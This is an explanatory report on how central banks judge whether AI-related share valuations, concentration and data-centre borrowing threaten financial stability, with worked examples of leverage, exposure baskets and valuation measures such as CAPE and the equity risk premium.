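# How central banks assess whether AI-linked valuations and leverage threaten financial stability

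## What financial stability reports do and how they define systemic risk

A financial stability report is a central bank's regular public assessment of what could stop the financial system from working and how well the system would cope. The Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) each publish one twice a year, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes a global equivalent. Their staff examine share prices, bond yields, banks' accounts and the debts of companies and investment funds for weak points. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become more prominent in these reports since 2024. The share prices of companies that build AI, or supply those that do, reflect expectations of very large future profits, and the data centres that run AI increasingly depend on borrowed money.

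Financial stability committees worry about systemic risk, the risk that losses spread until the financial system can no longer provide payments, credit or insurance to the economy. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter from the British finance ministry to the Bank of England, lists much the same functions when it explains the purpose of financial stability. In 2009 the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board gave the G20 governments a two-part test for systemic risk. Damage to all or part of the financial system must disrupt financial services, and the disruption must be capable of seriously harming the wider economy. Most losses in financial markets do not concern the committees, because payments and bank lending continue. Even a very large fall in AI shares could meet neither condition of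 the test.

The Bank of England Act 1998 also lists some kinds of systemic risk. It names the connections between financial institutions, the distribution of risk across the sector, and unsustainable levels of leverage, debt or credit growth, but not high share prices.

### Who writes the reports

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body responsible for identifying and reducing systemic risk, writes the British report. It has twelve voting members, including the Governor, four deputy governors and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, the markets regulator. The law requires the FPC to publish the report twice each calendar year and, in the July edition, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it had to account for its own actions as well as describe the risks. The FPC also has a secondary duty to support the government's economic policy, including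 growth, and the Bank of England Act 1998 does not authorise it to do serious lasting harm to the financial sector's contribution to growth. The two duties are mostly compatible. In the December edition, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the FPC argued that a stable system lowers the cost of borrowing and so encourages long-term investment. The duties can conflict over AI, because the data-centre spending that worries the committee also supports growth.

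The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has published the US report since 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists minimising and containing systemic risks among the central bank's five functions. The Board publishes the reports to promote public understanding, transparency and accountability, according to an archive entry for the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2018) and its successors.

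The ECB prepares its *Financial Stability Review* with a committee drawn from the EU's national central banks. According to the foreword of the 2026 edition, the report aims to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks. The IMF, which is neither a central bank nor a bank supervisor, publishes its *Global Financial Stability Report* each April and October as part of its monitoring of member economies.

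### Shocks, vulnerabilities and resilience

All four institutions distinguish between shocks, vulnerabilities and resilience in roughly the same way. A shock is an event that sets off losses, such as a war or a run of disappointing profits. A vulnerability is a lasting weakness, such as high borrowing, that makes shocks more damaging. Resilience is the capacity of banks, funds, firms and households to absorb losses without cutting back in ways that spread them. The damage depends on all three, so a small shock can cause a crisis and a large one can fade in a few weeks.

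The British government bond market has faced two severe shocks within four years and coped only with the second. In September 2022 an unfunded tax-cutting budget pushed up yields on gilts, as British government bonds are known. Pension schemes had invested in leveraged funds that held gilts, and those funds had to sell into a falling market to meet demands for cash. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of gilts to stop the spiral of forced sales and falling prices. In 2026 war in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made yields jump again, and hedge funds amplified the move by selling assets to cut their borrowing. The market coped this time, which the Bank of England attributed partly to more resilient pension-linked funds and money market funds, and to repo markets (where investors borrow cash against bonds) that kept working.

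Economists at the Federal Reserve had set out this approach a decade earlier in *Financial Stability Monitoring* (Adrian, Covitz and Liang, 2013). They argued that because shocks are hard to predict or prevent, authorities do better to track the weaknesses that would amplify them. The main ones they named were underpriced risk, leverage, maturity transformation (funding long-term assets with money that lenders can soon withdraw), interconnectedness and complexity. They proposed monitoring these in the largest financial institutions, the non-bank lenders then known as shadow banks, asset markets, and the households and businesses that borrow. They also acknowledged that measures to reduce vulnerabilities in advance make finance more expensive in ordinary times.

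The Fed condensed the scheme into four published categories, and the Federal Reserve's *Overview* (2026) gives a reading for each as of May.

- **Asset valuations**, which the Fed called elevated. Staff compare share prices with company earnings, corporate bond yields with government ones, and house prices with rents. High prices matter because they leave further to fall. American Banker's *Fed points to market froth as leading stability risk* quotes the Fed's view that valuation pressures "may increase the possibility of outsized drops".
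- **Borrowing by businesses and households**, at a moderate level. The evidence here includes total debt relative to GDP, missed payments, and how many times over a company's earnings cover its interest bill.
- **Leverage in the financial sector**, which the Fed rated notable. Banks reported capital near historic highs, but hedge fund leverage was close to its record and concentrated in a few large funds.
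- **Funding risks**, again moderate. The danger is that depositors or investors all ask for their money back at once. Banks relied much less on uninsured deposits than in 2022, though some funds that lend to private companies had begun to limit withdrawals.

AI has no separate category in this framework. Its share prices fall under valuations, its bonds under business borrowing, and the hedge funds that buy its shares with borrowed money under financial-sector leverage. A great deal can therefore happen in AI finance without changing a category's overall assessment. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's November report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes business and household borrowing as still moderate because total business debt had kept shrinking relative to GDP. In the same category, the Fed described very rapid growth in debt to pay for advanced computing. The framework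 also has no category for interconnectedness or complexity, the two weaknesses on the 2013 list that AI's more elaborate financing arrangements are most likely to increase.

In July 2026, the Bank of England described several roles for AI in systemic risk. AI can create a new vulnerability, for instance when a handful of companies come to dominate share indices. Bad news about AI can also be the trigger that exposes an existing vulnerability, such as leverage. And because most large AI companies are listed abroad, AI makes the UK more likely to suffer a shock from overseas.

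### Leverage, and why falling share prices are seldom enough

Leverage is the use of borrowed money or derivatives to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own capital (its equity) and $80 million of borrowed money. Its leverage, assets divided by equity, is 5. Share prices then fall by 10%.

| $ million | Before | After a 10% fall | After selling to restore leverage |
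|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Debt | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Equity | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Leverage | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The fund has lost half its equity, and its leverage has nearly doubled even though it has not borrowed more. If its lenders insist on the original leverage, it has to sell $40 million of shares, more than two-fifths of what it has left. In general, if prices fall by a fraction f, a fund with initial leverage L must sell shares worth (L − 1) × f times the original value of its holding to restore that leverage. An investor with no debt has leverage of 1 and does not have to sell anything. With leverage of 10, a 10% fall wipes out the equity.

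Forced sales push prices down further, which forces the next leveraged holder to sell too. A fund in trouble also sells whatever it can, which may include government bonds, so the selling can depress markets unrelated to the first loss. If prices fall far enough, the lenders lose too. After a 30% fall, the shares in the example are worth $70 million against a debt of $80 million. If the lender is a highly leveraged bank, its own creditors may start to doubt that it can repay them.

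When shareholders have not borrowed, a fall in share prices puts nobody in default, because a share promises no fixed payment. The shareholders bear the losses themselves, though the economy still suffers because households that have lost wealth spend less and companies find it harder to raise money. The Bank of England followed this reasoning in July 2026 when it judged that an "equity shock in isolation" was unlikely to pose a direct risk to UK financial stability. It added that concentration, crowded trades and leverage could amplify the fall.

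The two American crashes of this century illustrate the difference. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, the index with the most internet companies, lost 78% of its value. The 2001 recession was mild and lasted eight months. House prices fell by a much smaller percentage after 2006, but their fall led to the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during that crisis, said in an April 2012 speech that the dot-com crash had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, at least as much as the housing bust. He explained that the mortgage losses did more damage because they hit institutions with too much debt, much of it short-term. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 turned the crisis into a panic, began that year with about $31 of assets for every dollar of equity.

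The contrast is slightly overstated, because debt financed part of the dot-com boom. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable that had few users for years, and in 2002 WorldCom became the largest bankruptcy the United States had seen until then. Its bondholders lost a great deal, but they could absorb most of the losses, and the banking system remained stable. The telecoms boom is probably the closer precedent for AI. According to 樊, the Fed's November 2026 report compares data-centre construction with the telecoms build-out and finds that the pace of investment may soon overtake it. Strong cash flow had limited the big cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year.

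### The historical record on credit and asset prices

In *Leveraged Bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) collected share prices, house prices and bank lending for 17 advanced economies over about 140 years. They counted an episode as a bubble if real prices rose more than one standard deviation above their trend in that country and later fell by more than 15% within three years. They then compared the recessions that followed bubbles with and without unusually fast growth in bank lending. Share-price bubbles without a credit boom did fairly little harm. With a credit boom, a financial crisis was more likely, the recession was deeper and the recovery was slower, and housing bubbles with a credit boom did the most harm.

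This supports the FPC's relaxed view of a fall in share prices alone, but it is less useful to a committee during a boom. The definition of a bubble includes the crash, so it can't be applied until the crash has happened. The credit measure also covers only bank lending, while much of the money for data centres comes from bonds and private funds.

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often a financial crisis follows rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, a question a committee can also examine using its own data. The paper covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It places a country in the "red zone" when three-year debt growth is in the top fifth of the historical range and three-year asset price growth is in the top third. It applies this test separately to businesses, using business debt and share prices, and to households,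 using household debt and house prices. The chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40% in the red zone, compared with about 7% in normal times. The red-zone figure was slightly higher for businesses than for households.

Booms in corporate debt and share prices, like housing booms, can therefore end in crisis, and AI would produce a boom of this kind if it grew large enough. Much of the added risk came in the second and third years, so the warning tends to come early. But a 40% crisis rate means that most red-zone episodes passed without a crisis inside the window, so a committee that tightened policy in every episode would be wrong most of the time.

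The United States today would meet the test's price condition far more easily than its debt condition, because business debt has been falling relative to GDP. AI borrowing may still be too small to matter for the financial system, or national totals may be the wrong measure for detecting a boom concentrated in a few dozen companies and their lenders. The historical studies cannot show which explanation is right because they used only national totals.

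### How AI entered the reports

AI first appeared in the reports as a concern about share prices. In November 2024 the ECB wrote that the concentration of the stock market in a few large firms raised the possibility of "an AI-related asset price bubble". Reuters' *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024) reported that the ECB also thought investment funds could make a fall worse, because they held little cash and might have to sell assets to pay investors who wanted to leave. That account did not include borrowing by the AI companies themselves.

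A year later the concern had spread. The overview to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in November, listed a sharp fall in asset prices, perhaps after a turn in sentiment about AI, among the risks that the Fed's market contacts mentioned most often. Commons (2025) reported in *DM BRIEF* that in December the FPC called many valuations "materially stretched", particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The same edition included the FPC's observation, which has mattered more since, that AI companies' investment had outgrown the cash their businesses generated during 2025 and that they had begun to turn to outside finance.

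By July 2026 the Bank of England had given the subject its own chapter, separate from the one on AI and cyberattacks. The chapter examines two channels, the financing of AI infrastructure and the speed at which businesses and households adopt the technology. These are connected because slow adoption would reduce the revenue available to repay the debt. The FPC judged at the time that the modest amount of AI debt outstanding had contained the immediate risk, but that potential risks were building rapidly.

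The autumn editions examined AI-related debt in more detail. The Fed's report of 13 November was its first to look closely at the AI build-out, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). AI had become the risk that the Fed's contacts named most often, cited by 87% of them, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The ECB listed AI valuations ahead of public finances and geopolitical tension in the headline of its November overview, and included separate boxes on AI's debt financing and on big technology companies' euro-denominated bonds. On 26 November the Bank of England warned that the scale and breadth of the financing AI requires was making the global system more vulnerable to setbacks, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and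 Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported.

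## Deciding which companies and debts count as AI exposure

Any figure for AI exposure depends on which companies or debts it includes. No accounting standard defines an AI company, and central banks have not agreed on a definition. They borrow lists from investment banks and funds, or write their own. The choice of list affects every later estimate, from how expensive AI shares look to how much a fall in their value would cost.

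### Baskets of AI shares

The usual method is a basket, a fixed list of shares whose combined market value represents the sector. *All chips in!* (October 2025), a short Bank of England staff analysis, used JP Morgan's basket of 30 companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The basket includes property, power and consumer companies as well as technology firms. Those 30 companies made up about 26% of the index's value in late 2022 and 44% in October 2025.

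By July 2026 the Bank of England had a second method, which counted a company as an AI company if investment funds specialising in AI held it. On this measure, AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from around a quarter at the end of 2022. The method works in any country, whereas JP Morgan's basket contains only S&P 500 members. But it relies on the judgement of fund managers, who sell AI-themed funds and may add a company only after its shares have risen.

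The July report also removed the 30 AI shares on JP Morgan's list from the S&P 500 to see whether the rest of the market was expensive too. An AI supplier that isn't on the list is counted in the rest of the market and can make it look more expensive.

The ECB has used several groups of companies to represent AI exposure. *What's behind the resilience of US equity prices* (Grothe, Manu and Tomov, 2024) singled out the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The slides for the ECB's May 2026 review chart the AI Winner Index compiled by the Swiss bank UBS, while its November review refers more loosely to "AI-related firms".

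| Group of companies | Share of the S&P 500 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan's 30 shares | 26% | Late 2022 |
| JP Morgan's 30 shares | 44% | October 2025 |
| Holdings of AI-focused funds | Around 25% | December 2022 |
| Holdings of AI-focused funds | Around 50% | June 2026 |
| Magnificent Seven | Around 34% | May 2026 |

The gap between 44% and around half probably comes mostly from the figures' different dates. The two baskets gave almost the same share in 2022, and the later figures are eight months apart. For a fixed group of companies to go from 44% of an index to 50%, its value must outgrow the rest by about 27%. That is plausible because the main index of semiconductor shares nearly doubled within six months during this period. Differences in definition may still account for a few points, since "around half" is rounded and two lists with the same total in 2022 can contain different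 companies.

Most of the gap between the Magnificent Seven and the fund-based basket comes from which companies each includes. The 34% comes from *SpaceX and the new power of index mechanics* (Financial Investigator, 2026), an asset manager's commentary published only a month before the Bank's June figure, and AI shares could not have gained 16 percentage points of the index in that time. The Magnificent Seven exclude most chipmakers and all the power companies but include Apple, which is debatable as an AI company.

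*All chips in!* also describes a supply chain much longer than any of these lists, running from cloud companies and chipmakers through cooling equipment and data-centre operators to electricity, copper and uranium. Events in January 2025 support such a wide definition. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed to need far less computing power than its rivals, and the share prices of many companies lower down the chain fell. Vistra, a Texan power company, lost 28% in a day, more than Nvidia did, so investors who thought of it as an ordinary utility had a large AI exposure without knowing it.

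All these lists concentrate on companies that investors expect to gain from AI. Other companies stand to lose from it, and new AI models set off a reassessment of software businesses in early 2026. The ECB's May slides plot software companies separately from the AI winners. A firm such as Salesforce, which *All chips in!* classed as an AI application provider, could belong in either group. If AI disappoints, the losers' shares might rise and offset a little of the damage. A basket of winners would not include that offset.

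### The United States, East Asia and the United Kingdom

The Bank's fund-based chart covers five markets. AI's share is high in the United States and East Asia, where the largest companies in the supply chain list their shares. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, makes up more than a third of Taiwan's index, the TAIEX. In South Korea, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI processors, dominate the KOSPI 200. Japan's market is broader and includes carmakers and banks as well as chip-equipment makers and the AI investor SoftBank. The UK is much less exposed than the others because banks, drugmakers, and oil and mining companies lead the FTSE 100, and the British chip designer Arm lists its shares in New York.

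These shares are not strictly comparable, because a narrower index gives large companies more weight. Japan's figure uses the TOPIX 100, which contains only the hundred largest companies, while the TAIEX covers nearly every company on Taiwan's main exchange.

A country's index covers companies listed there, but its savers may own very different shares. The S&P 500 accounts for about half the value of the world's listed shares, and AI companies account for about half of the S&P 500, so American AI companies make up roughly a quarter of the world market. A British pension fund that tracks a global index has about a quarter of its equity holdings in them, whatever the FTSE 100 contains.

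### Sources of error in the baskets

The baskets include the full market value of diversified companies, even though Amazon also runs shops and Samsung also makes phones and televisions. Counting only the part of each company that depends on AI would be hard, because few companies report their AI revenue separately and current revenue is a poor guide when the share price rests on profits expected years from now.

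An index of five invented companies shows how much the choice of measure matters. The first measure counts the whole value of any company that an AI-focused fund might reasonably hold. The second multiplies each company's value by the share of its revenue that comes from AI.

| Company | Market value, $ billion | AI share of revenue | Counted whole | Counted by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 250 | 80% | 250 | 200 |
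| Cloud and shopping group | 300 | 30% | 300 | 90 |
| Phone maker | 200 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Power company | 50 | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| Bank | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **800** | **330** |

AI exposure is 80% of the index on the first measure and 33% on the second. If everything counted as AI lost 40% of its value, the index would fall by 32% on the first measure and 13% on the second. The better measure depends on how investors would react. The first is more accurate if the cloud group has spent its cash on data centres that turn out to be unprofitable, because its whole share price may then fall. If its shopping business would keep its value, the second is more accurate. A committee worried about a severe shock has reason to prefer the first, as long as it remembers that 80% is close to an upper limit.

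Measuring AI exposure by its share of a stock index understates it when major AI companies are unlisted. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI laboratories, were still unlisted when the Bank made its June calculation, so their value counted only in part, through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic. Once the laboratories enter an index, AI's measured share will jump even though the economy's dependence on AI has not changed, and the analyst will count those stakes twice. Financial Investigator estimated that adding SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to the Magnificent Seven would lift the group from about 34% of the S&P 500 to about 40%.

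The third error, hindsight, affects the claim that AI's share has doubled since 2022. The Bank calculated the shares for every date using the companies that were in each index on 25 June 2026. The 2022 total therefore includes Palantir, a data-analysis company that joined the S&P 500 in September 2024, and omits companies that have since left. This keeps changes in membership from affecting the trend, but it means the 2022 figure doesn't describe the index as it was in 2022. The distortion is probably small, because the companies that enter and leave are mostly small relative to the index.

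Choosing the AI companies with hindsight could matter more. Suppose that in 2022 ten companies worth $10 billion each look like promising AI businesses, in an index worth $400 billion. By 2026, five of them have quadrupled in value, five have halved, and the rest of the index has grown from $300 billion to $375 billion. An analyst who draws up the list in 2026 and includes only the five winners finds that AI's share of the index rose from 12.5% to 33%, while one using the original 2022 list finds a rise from 25% to 37.5%.

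The Bank gives no date for the fund holdings behind its basket. If they are recent, some of the doubling comes from selecting companies that had already done well. JP Morgan's basket can't show whether this happened, because its 30 companies are also ones that AI was already affecting heavily by 2025. The June 2026 level of around half is more reliable than the growth rate, because it compares today's companies with today's index.

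### The changing list of hyperscalers and the Fed's definition by purpose

For borrowing, central banks often start with the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies building AI data centres, but the list keeps changing. A footnote in *All chips in!* names Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle among them but omits Amazon, the largest cloud provider. The Bank of England's July 2026 report counts five, including Amazon. By November the Bank had added a sixth, SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Lichtenberg reported that the Federal Reserve's November report uses a group of seven. Each addition raises the group's total borrowing even if no company has borrowed more, so comparisons of the Bank's July and November figures should exclude SpaceX.

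The Fed also classifies debt by the purpose of the borrowing. Its category for debt related to "advanced computing" covers private loans, structured credit and project finance as well as corporate bonds, as 樊 explains. It includes a property developer's debt for building data centres and, in principle, leaves out a bond that Amazon issues to pay for warehouses. But companies often borrow for general purposes, so someone has to judge where the money went. Private loans are even harder to count because many of their terms never become public.

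The two approaches give very different shares of investment-grade bonds, the debt of companies with a low risk of default. The Bank of England estimated that AI-related bonds from hyperscalers would make up around 8% of corporate issuance in 2026, according to Morningstar, while 樊 puts the Fed's figure for advanced computing at about 31%. The Fed counts more borrowers and leaves banks and other financial companies, which issue a large part of all investment-grade debt, out of the total. The share also depends on which currencies are included. In July the Bank put five hyperscalers at over 15% of issuance in US dollars alone. None of these figures is wrong, but quoting 8% one month and 31% the next would falsely suggest a surge.

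For bank lending, the Fed again measures exposure by type of borrower. Its estimate for large American banks covers big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). It also includes special-purpose entities, which are separate legal entities set up to own an asset and borrow against it. Most customers of a typical utility have nothing to do with AI, so utilities raise the same problem as other diversified companies.

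### Measuring concentration

Central banks can measure concentration, the extent to which a few companies dominate an index, without deciding which companies count as AI companies. The simplest measure adds up the weights of the largest members. According to AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce, the FPC noted in October 2025 that the five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, the highest share in half a century.

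A fuller measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of every company's squared weight. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. In the invented index above, the weights are 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.20. Their squares add up to 0.235, which is equivalent to about 4.3 equal-sized companies, so the index looks well spread.

But four of the five would probably fall together on bad news about AI. Treating them as a single block with a weight of 0.8 raises the sum of squared weights to 0.68, equivalent to about 1.5 companies. Standard concentration measures miss this shared exposure, and correcting them requires a list of AI companies, which these measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Committees therefore need both standard concentration measures and figures based on a list of AI companies.

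### How index funds pass concentration on to savers

An index fund holds every company in an index in proportion to its market value. When AI shares outperform the others, their weight in the fund rises without the manager or the saver doing anything. The fund invests new contributions at the same weights, so based on the Bank's June figure, about £50 of every £100 paid into an S&P 500 fund went into AI companies.

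The ECB calculates that rising valuations produced around 70% of the increase in euro area holdings of US shares between 2015 and 2025, and net purchases produced the other 30%. The purchases go mainly through investment funds. In a box for the ECB's May review, Bosio (2026) identified the AI investment boom as the most important US economic factor driving recent flows.

Funds that track an index must buy a newly listed company when it joins the index, whatever the price. Aegon, a Dutch asset manager, expects these funds to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares after the largest AI listings, according to the trade publication Investment Officer. The timing depends on the index provider. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq have moved towards admitting very large companies quickly, while S&P Dow Jones Indices prefers a longer wait, according to an article in the Swiss investment magazine payoff.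 Two savers with similar-looking funds could therefore buy into the same AI company months apart and at very different prices.

Euro area households have about €440 billion of exposure to American technology firms, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Eurozone households have 440 billion in exposure to US tech firms*, which cites an ECB blog post, *The AI boom*, by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026). Insurers and pension funds also invest in these companies (Politis, *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely*), so households bear some of the risk through their policies and pensions too. The €440 billion covers technology in general, including software firms that AI may harm, and any of the AI baskets would give a different figure.

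## Testing whether AI share prices are too high

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so every test of its price compares it with some estimate of those profits. Central banks mostly use four measures: the forward price-to-earnings ratio, the cyclically adjusted ratio (CAPE), the excess CAPE yield and the equity risk premium. In November 2026 the results conflicted. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, pointed out that forward ratios had fallen sharply, particularly for the Magnificent Seven, while CAPE for the S&P 500 was still very high. Which result to trust depends on how reliable the profit forecasts behind the forward ratios are.

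### Why small changes in expected growth move prices so much

In the simplest valuation model, a share is worth the present value of all its future dividends. If next year's dividend is D, dividends then grow at a constant rate g for ever, and investors require an annual return of r, the price is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

as long as r is larger than g. The price therefore depends on the gap between the two rates. When the gap is narrow, a small change in either has a large effect.

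If a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year, investors require a 7% return and they expect dividends to grow 4.5% a year, the share is worth 1/(0.07 − 0.045), or $40. If they lower their growth estimate to 4%, it is worth 1/0.03, or $33.33. The price falls by about 17% even though next year's dividend is the same. For a slower-growing company, the same half-point cut, from 2% to 1.5%, lowers the price from $20 to $18.18, a loss of 9%. Investors in AI companies are paying for fast growth far into the future, so these shares react strongly to revised expectations. A half-point rise in the required return lowers the price by the same amount as a half-point cut in expected growth.

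Nobody can observe g. The four measures differ mainly in what they use in its place.

### Forward price-to-earnings

The Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* defines the forward price-to-earnings ratio (forward P/E) as the share price divided by expected earnings over the next 12 months. Calculating it requires only market prices and analysts' forecasts, and it responds quickly when profits change.

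On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500's forward P/E was 17.7, its lowest since November 2023, according to the market strategist Charlie Bilello, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The ratio had averaged 19.8 over five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen, so shares looked cheap against the first two averages and normal against the third. The Fed uses a longer history. In its November report the ratio was still above the historical median, according to 樊.

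The forward price-earnings ratio is only as reliable as the earnings forecasts it uses, which tend to be too high at the end of a boom. At the dot-com peak in early 2000, the S&P 500 traded at about 25 times expected earnings, which was expensive but much less alarming than its CAPE. Its companies' operating earnings then fell by about 31% in 2001. The ratio is especially misleading for cyclical businesses. Memory-chip makers often have their lowest forward ratios just before a slump, because analysts project profits earned during a shortage into a year when there may be a glut.

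### CAPE and the excess CAPE yield

CAPE divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. The economist Robert Shiller, who popularised it, publishes a monthly series for the US market that begins in 1881. Averaging over a decade smooths out recessions and booms, and using past earnings avoids the need for forecasts. CAPE has been near 40 only in the dot-com years and the present boom.

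CAPE has the opposite bias to the forward ratio, because it makes companies whose profits have grown quickly look expensive. Suppose two companies both trade at 20 times their latest annual earnings. One has increased its real earnings by 2% a year for a decade, so its ten-year average is 92% of the latest figure and its CAPE is about 22. The other has grown by 10% a year, so its average is 68% of the latest figure and its CAPE is about 30. This effect explains part of the rise in the S&P 500's CAPE, because fast-growing technology companies now make up far more of the index.

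CAPE is also a poor guide to timing. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) argues that a high reading signals lower long-term returns but does not predict an imminent crash.

The excess CAPE yield compares shares with bonds, and it is the Bank of England's preferred version. The formula is

Excess CAPE yield = 1/CAPE − real yield on long-term government bonds

The real yield is the yield after inflation. The calculation takes three steps, shown here with round numbers close to November 2026 levels.

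1. The S&P 500 stands at 7,300, and average real earnings over ten years are $187 per unit of the index. CAPE is 7,300/187, or 39.
2. The inverse of 39 is 2.56%. This is the earnings yield, the ten-year average profit per $100 of shares.
3. Ten-year US government bonds yield 4.8%, and investors expect inflation of 2.4%, which makes the real yield 2.4%. The excess CAPE yield is 2.56% − 2.4%, or about 0.2%.

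On these numbers, shares offer almost no extra return for their risk, but the result depends heavily on the inflation figure. Shiller's own version subtracts average inflation over the previous ten years, roughly 3.3%, which lowers the real bond yield to 1.5% and raises the excess CAPE yield to about 1.1%. Two analysts can differ by nearly a percentage point without either making a mistake, so a reading is comparable only with earlier ones from the same method.

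The excess CAPE yield has the same bias against growing companies as CAPE. It also falls whenever real bond yields rise, even if share prices and profits have not changed. The Bank of England ranks its current value against a history that starts in 2006, after the dot-com bubble, so even the lowest possible percentile would mean only that shares were more expensive relative to bonds than at any time since then.

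### The equity risk premium

The equity risk premium is the extra annual return that investors expect from shares over government bonds. A discounted-cash-flow model finds it by working backwards from the market price. The analyst forecasts the cash that companies will pay out in each future year, then looks for the premium that makes the present value of those payments equal to today's price:

P = Σ D(t)/(1 + b + premium)ᵗ

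Here D(t) is the expected payout in year t, including share buybacks, and b is the government bond yield. Analysts' forecasts usually supply the first few years, after which growth settles to a long-run rate close to that of the economy. If growth is constant throughout, the model reduces to the formula from the start of this section, rearranged:

Premium = D/P + g − b

With payouts of 2.6% of the share price, expected growth of 5% and a bond yield of 4.8%, the equity risk premium is 2.8%. If analysts become more enthusiastic and raise their growth forecast to 5.5% while the price stays the same, the premium rises to 3.3% and shares look better value. The model therefore makes prices look more reasonable when analysts are too optimistic about profits. A normal premium may just reflect bad forecasts, although a low one shows that investors are accepting little compensation for risk.

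Even so, recent estimates have been low. The Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* put the S&P 500's premium at the fifth percentile of its recent history, and the premium on Canadian shares at the second. The Fed estimates the premium more simply, by subtracting the real Treasury yield from the forward earnings yield, which is the inverse of the forward P/E. With a forward P/E of 17.7 and the 2.4% real yield used above, the premium is 5.6% − 2.4%, or 3.2%.

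This is three percentage points more than the excess CAPE yield of 0.2%. Both figures use the same index, day and bond yield, so the whole difference comes from the earnings. At a price of 7,300, a forward P/E of 17.7 implies expected earnings of about $412, which is 2.2 times the ten-year average of $187. A small part of the gap arises because analysts' forecasts leave out some costs that CAPE includes. Beyond that, preferring the forward measure to CAPE means expecting profits to stay at more than double their ten-year average.

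### What the central banks reported in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England was early to compare the market with the dot-com bubble. In October 2025 it observed that the earnings yield implied by CAPE was close to its lowest in 25 years (Fortune, 2025). The Fed and the ECB were also concerned that autumn. According to the ECB (2025), persistently high valuations and growing concentration had left stock markets vulnerable to sharp adjustments.

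| Date | Institution | Assessment of share prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Federal Reserve | Price-to-earnings ratio near the high end of its range; equity premium well below average |
| November 2025 | ECB | Sentiment could shift abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappoint |
| December 2025 | Bank of England | US valuations close to the most stretched since the dot-com bubble, UK valuations since the global financial crisis |
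| May 2026 | Federal Reserve | Price-to-earnings ratio in the upper part of its range; equity premium well below average |
| July 2026 | Bank of England | Excess CAPE yield moving down towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble |
| November 2026 | Federal Reserve | Forward P/E lower than a year earlier but above its median; equity premium near the low end of its range |
| November 2026 | ECB | Valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" |

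These assessments changed less over the year than the forward ratio did. The Bank of England still regarded share prices as stretched on some measures in its report of 26 November, after AI shares fell in the autumn, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

The comparison with the dot-com era is fair on CAPE but weaker on the other measures. The figures below are approximate, and the 2026 figures use the same inputs as the worked example.

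| Measure for the S&P 500 | Early 2000 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 44 | 39 |
| Forward P/E | 25 | 17.7 |
| Real ten-year bond yield | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Excess CAPE yield | −1.9% | 0.2% |
| Expected earnings divided by ten-year average | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In 2000 an investor could buy an inflation-protected government bond yielding more than 4%, and shares looked like poor value by comparison. Shares are cheaper today than they were then on both the forward ratio and the excess yield. But expected profits, shown in the last row, are further above their ten-year average than they were in 2000, so today's prices depend more on profits staying unusually high.

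### Shares outside AI

In July 2026, the Bank of England tested whether AI companies alone accounted for high share valuations by recalculating the excess CAPE yield without the 30 AI-related shares in JP Morgan's basket. The yield on the remaining companies was still around its lowest since 2007, and the Bank concluded that optimism about AI did not fully explain the stretched valuations.

Removing 30 of the market's most successful shares ought to take out many of the most expensive ones, which strengthens the result. The British market provides similar evidence. It contains few AI companies, yet in December 2025 the Bank considered its valuations the most stretched since the financial crisis.

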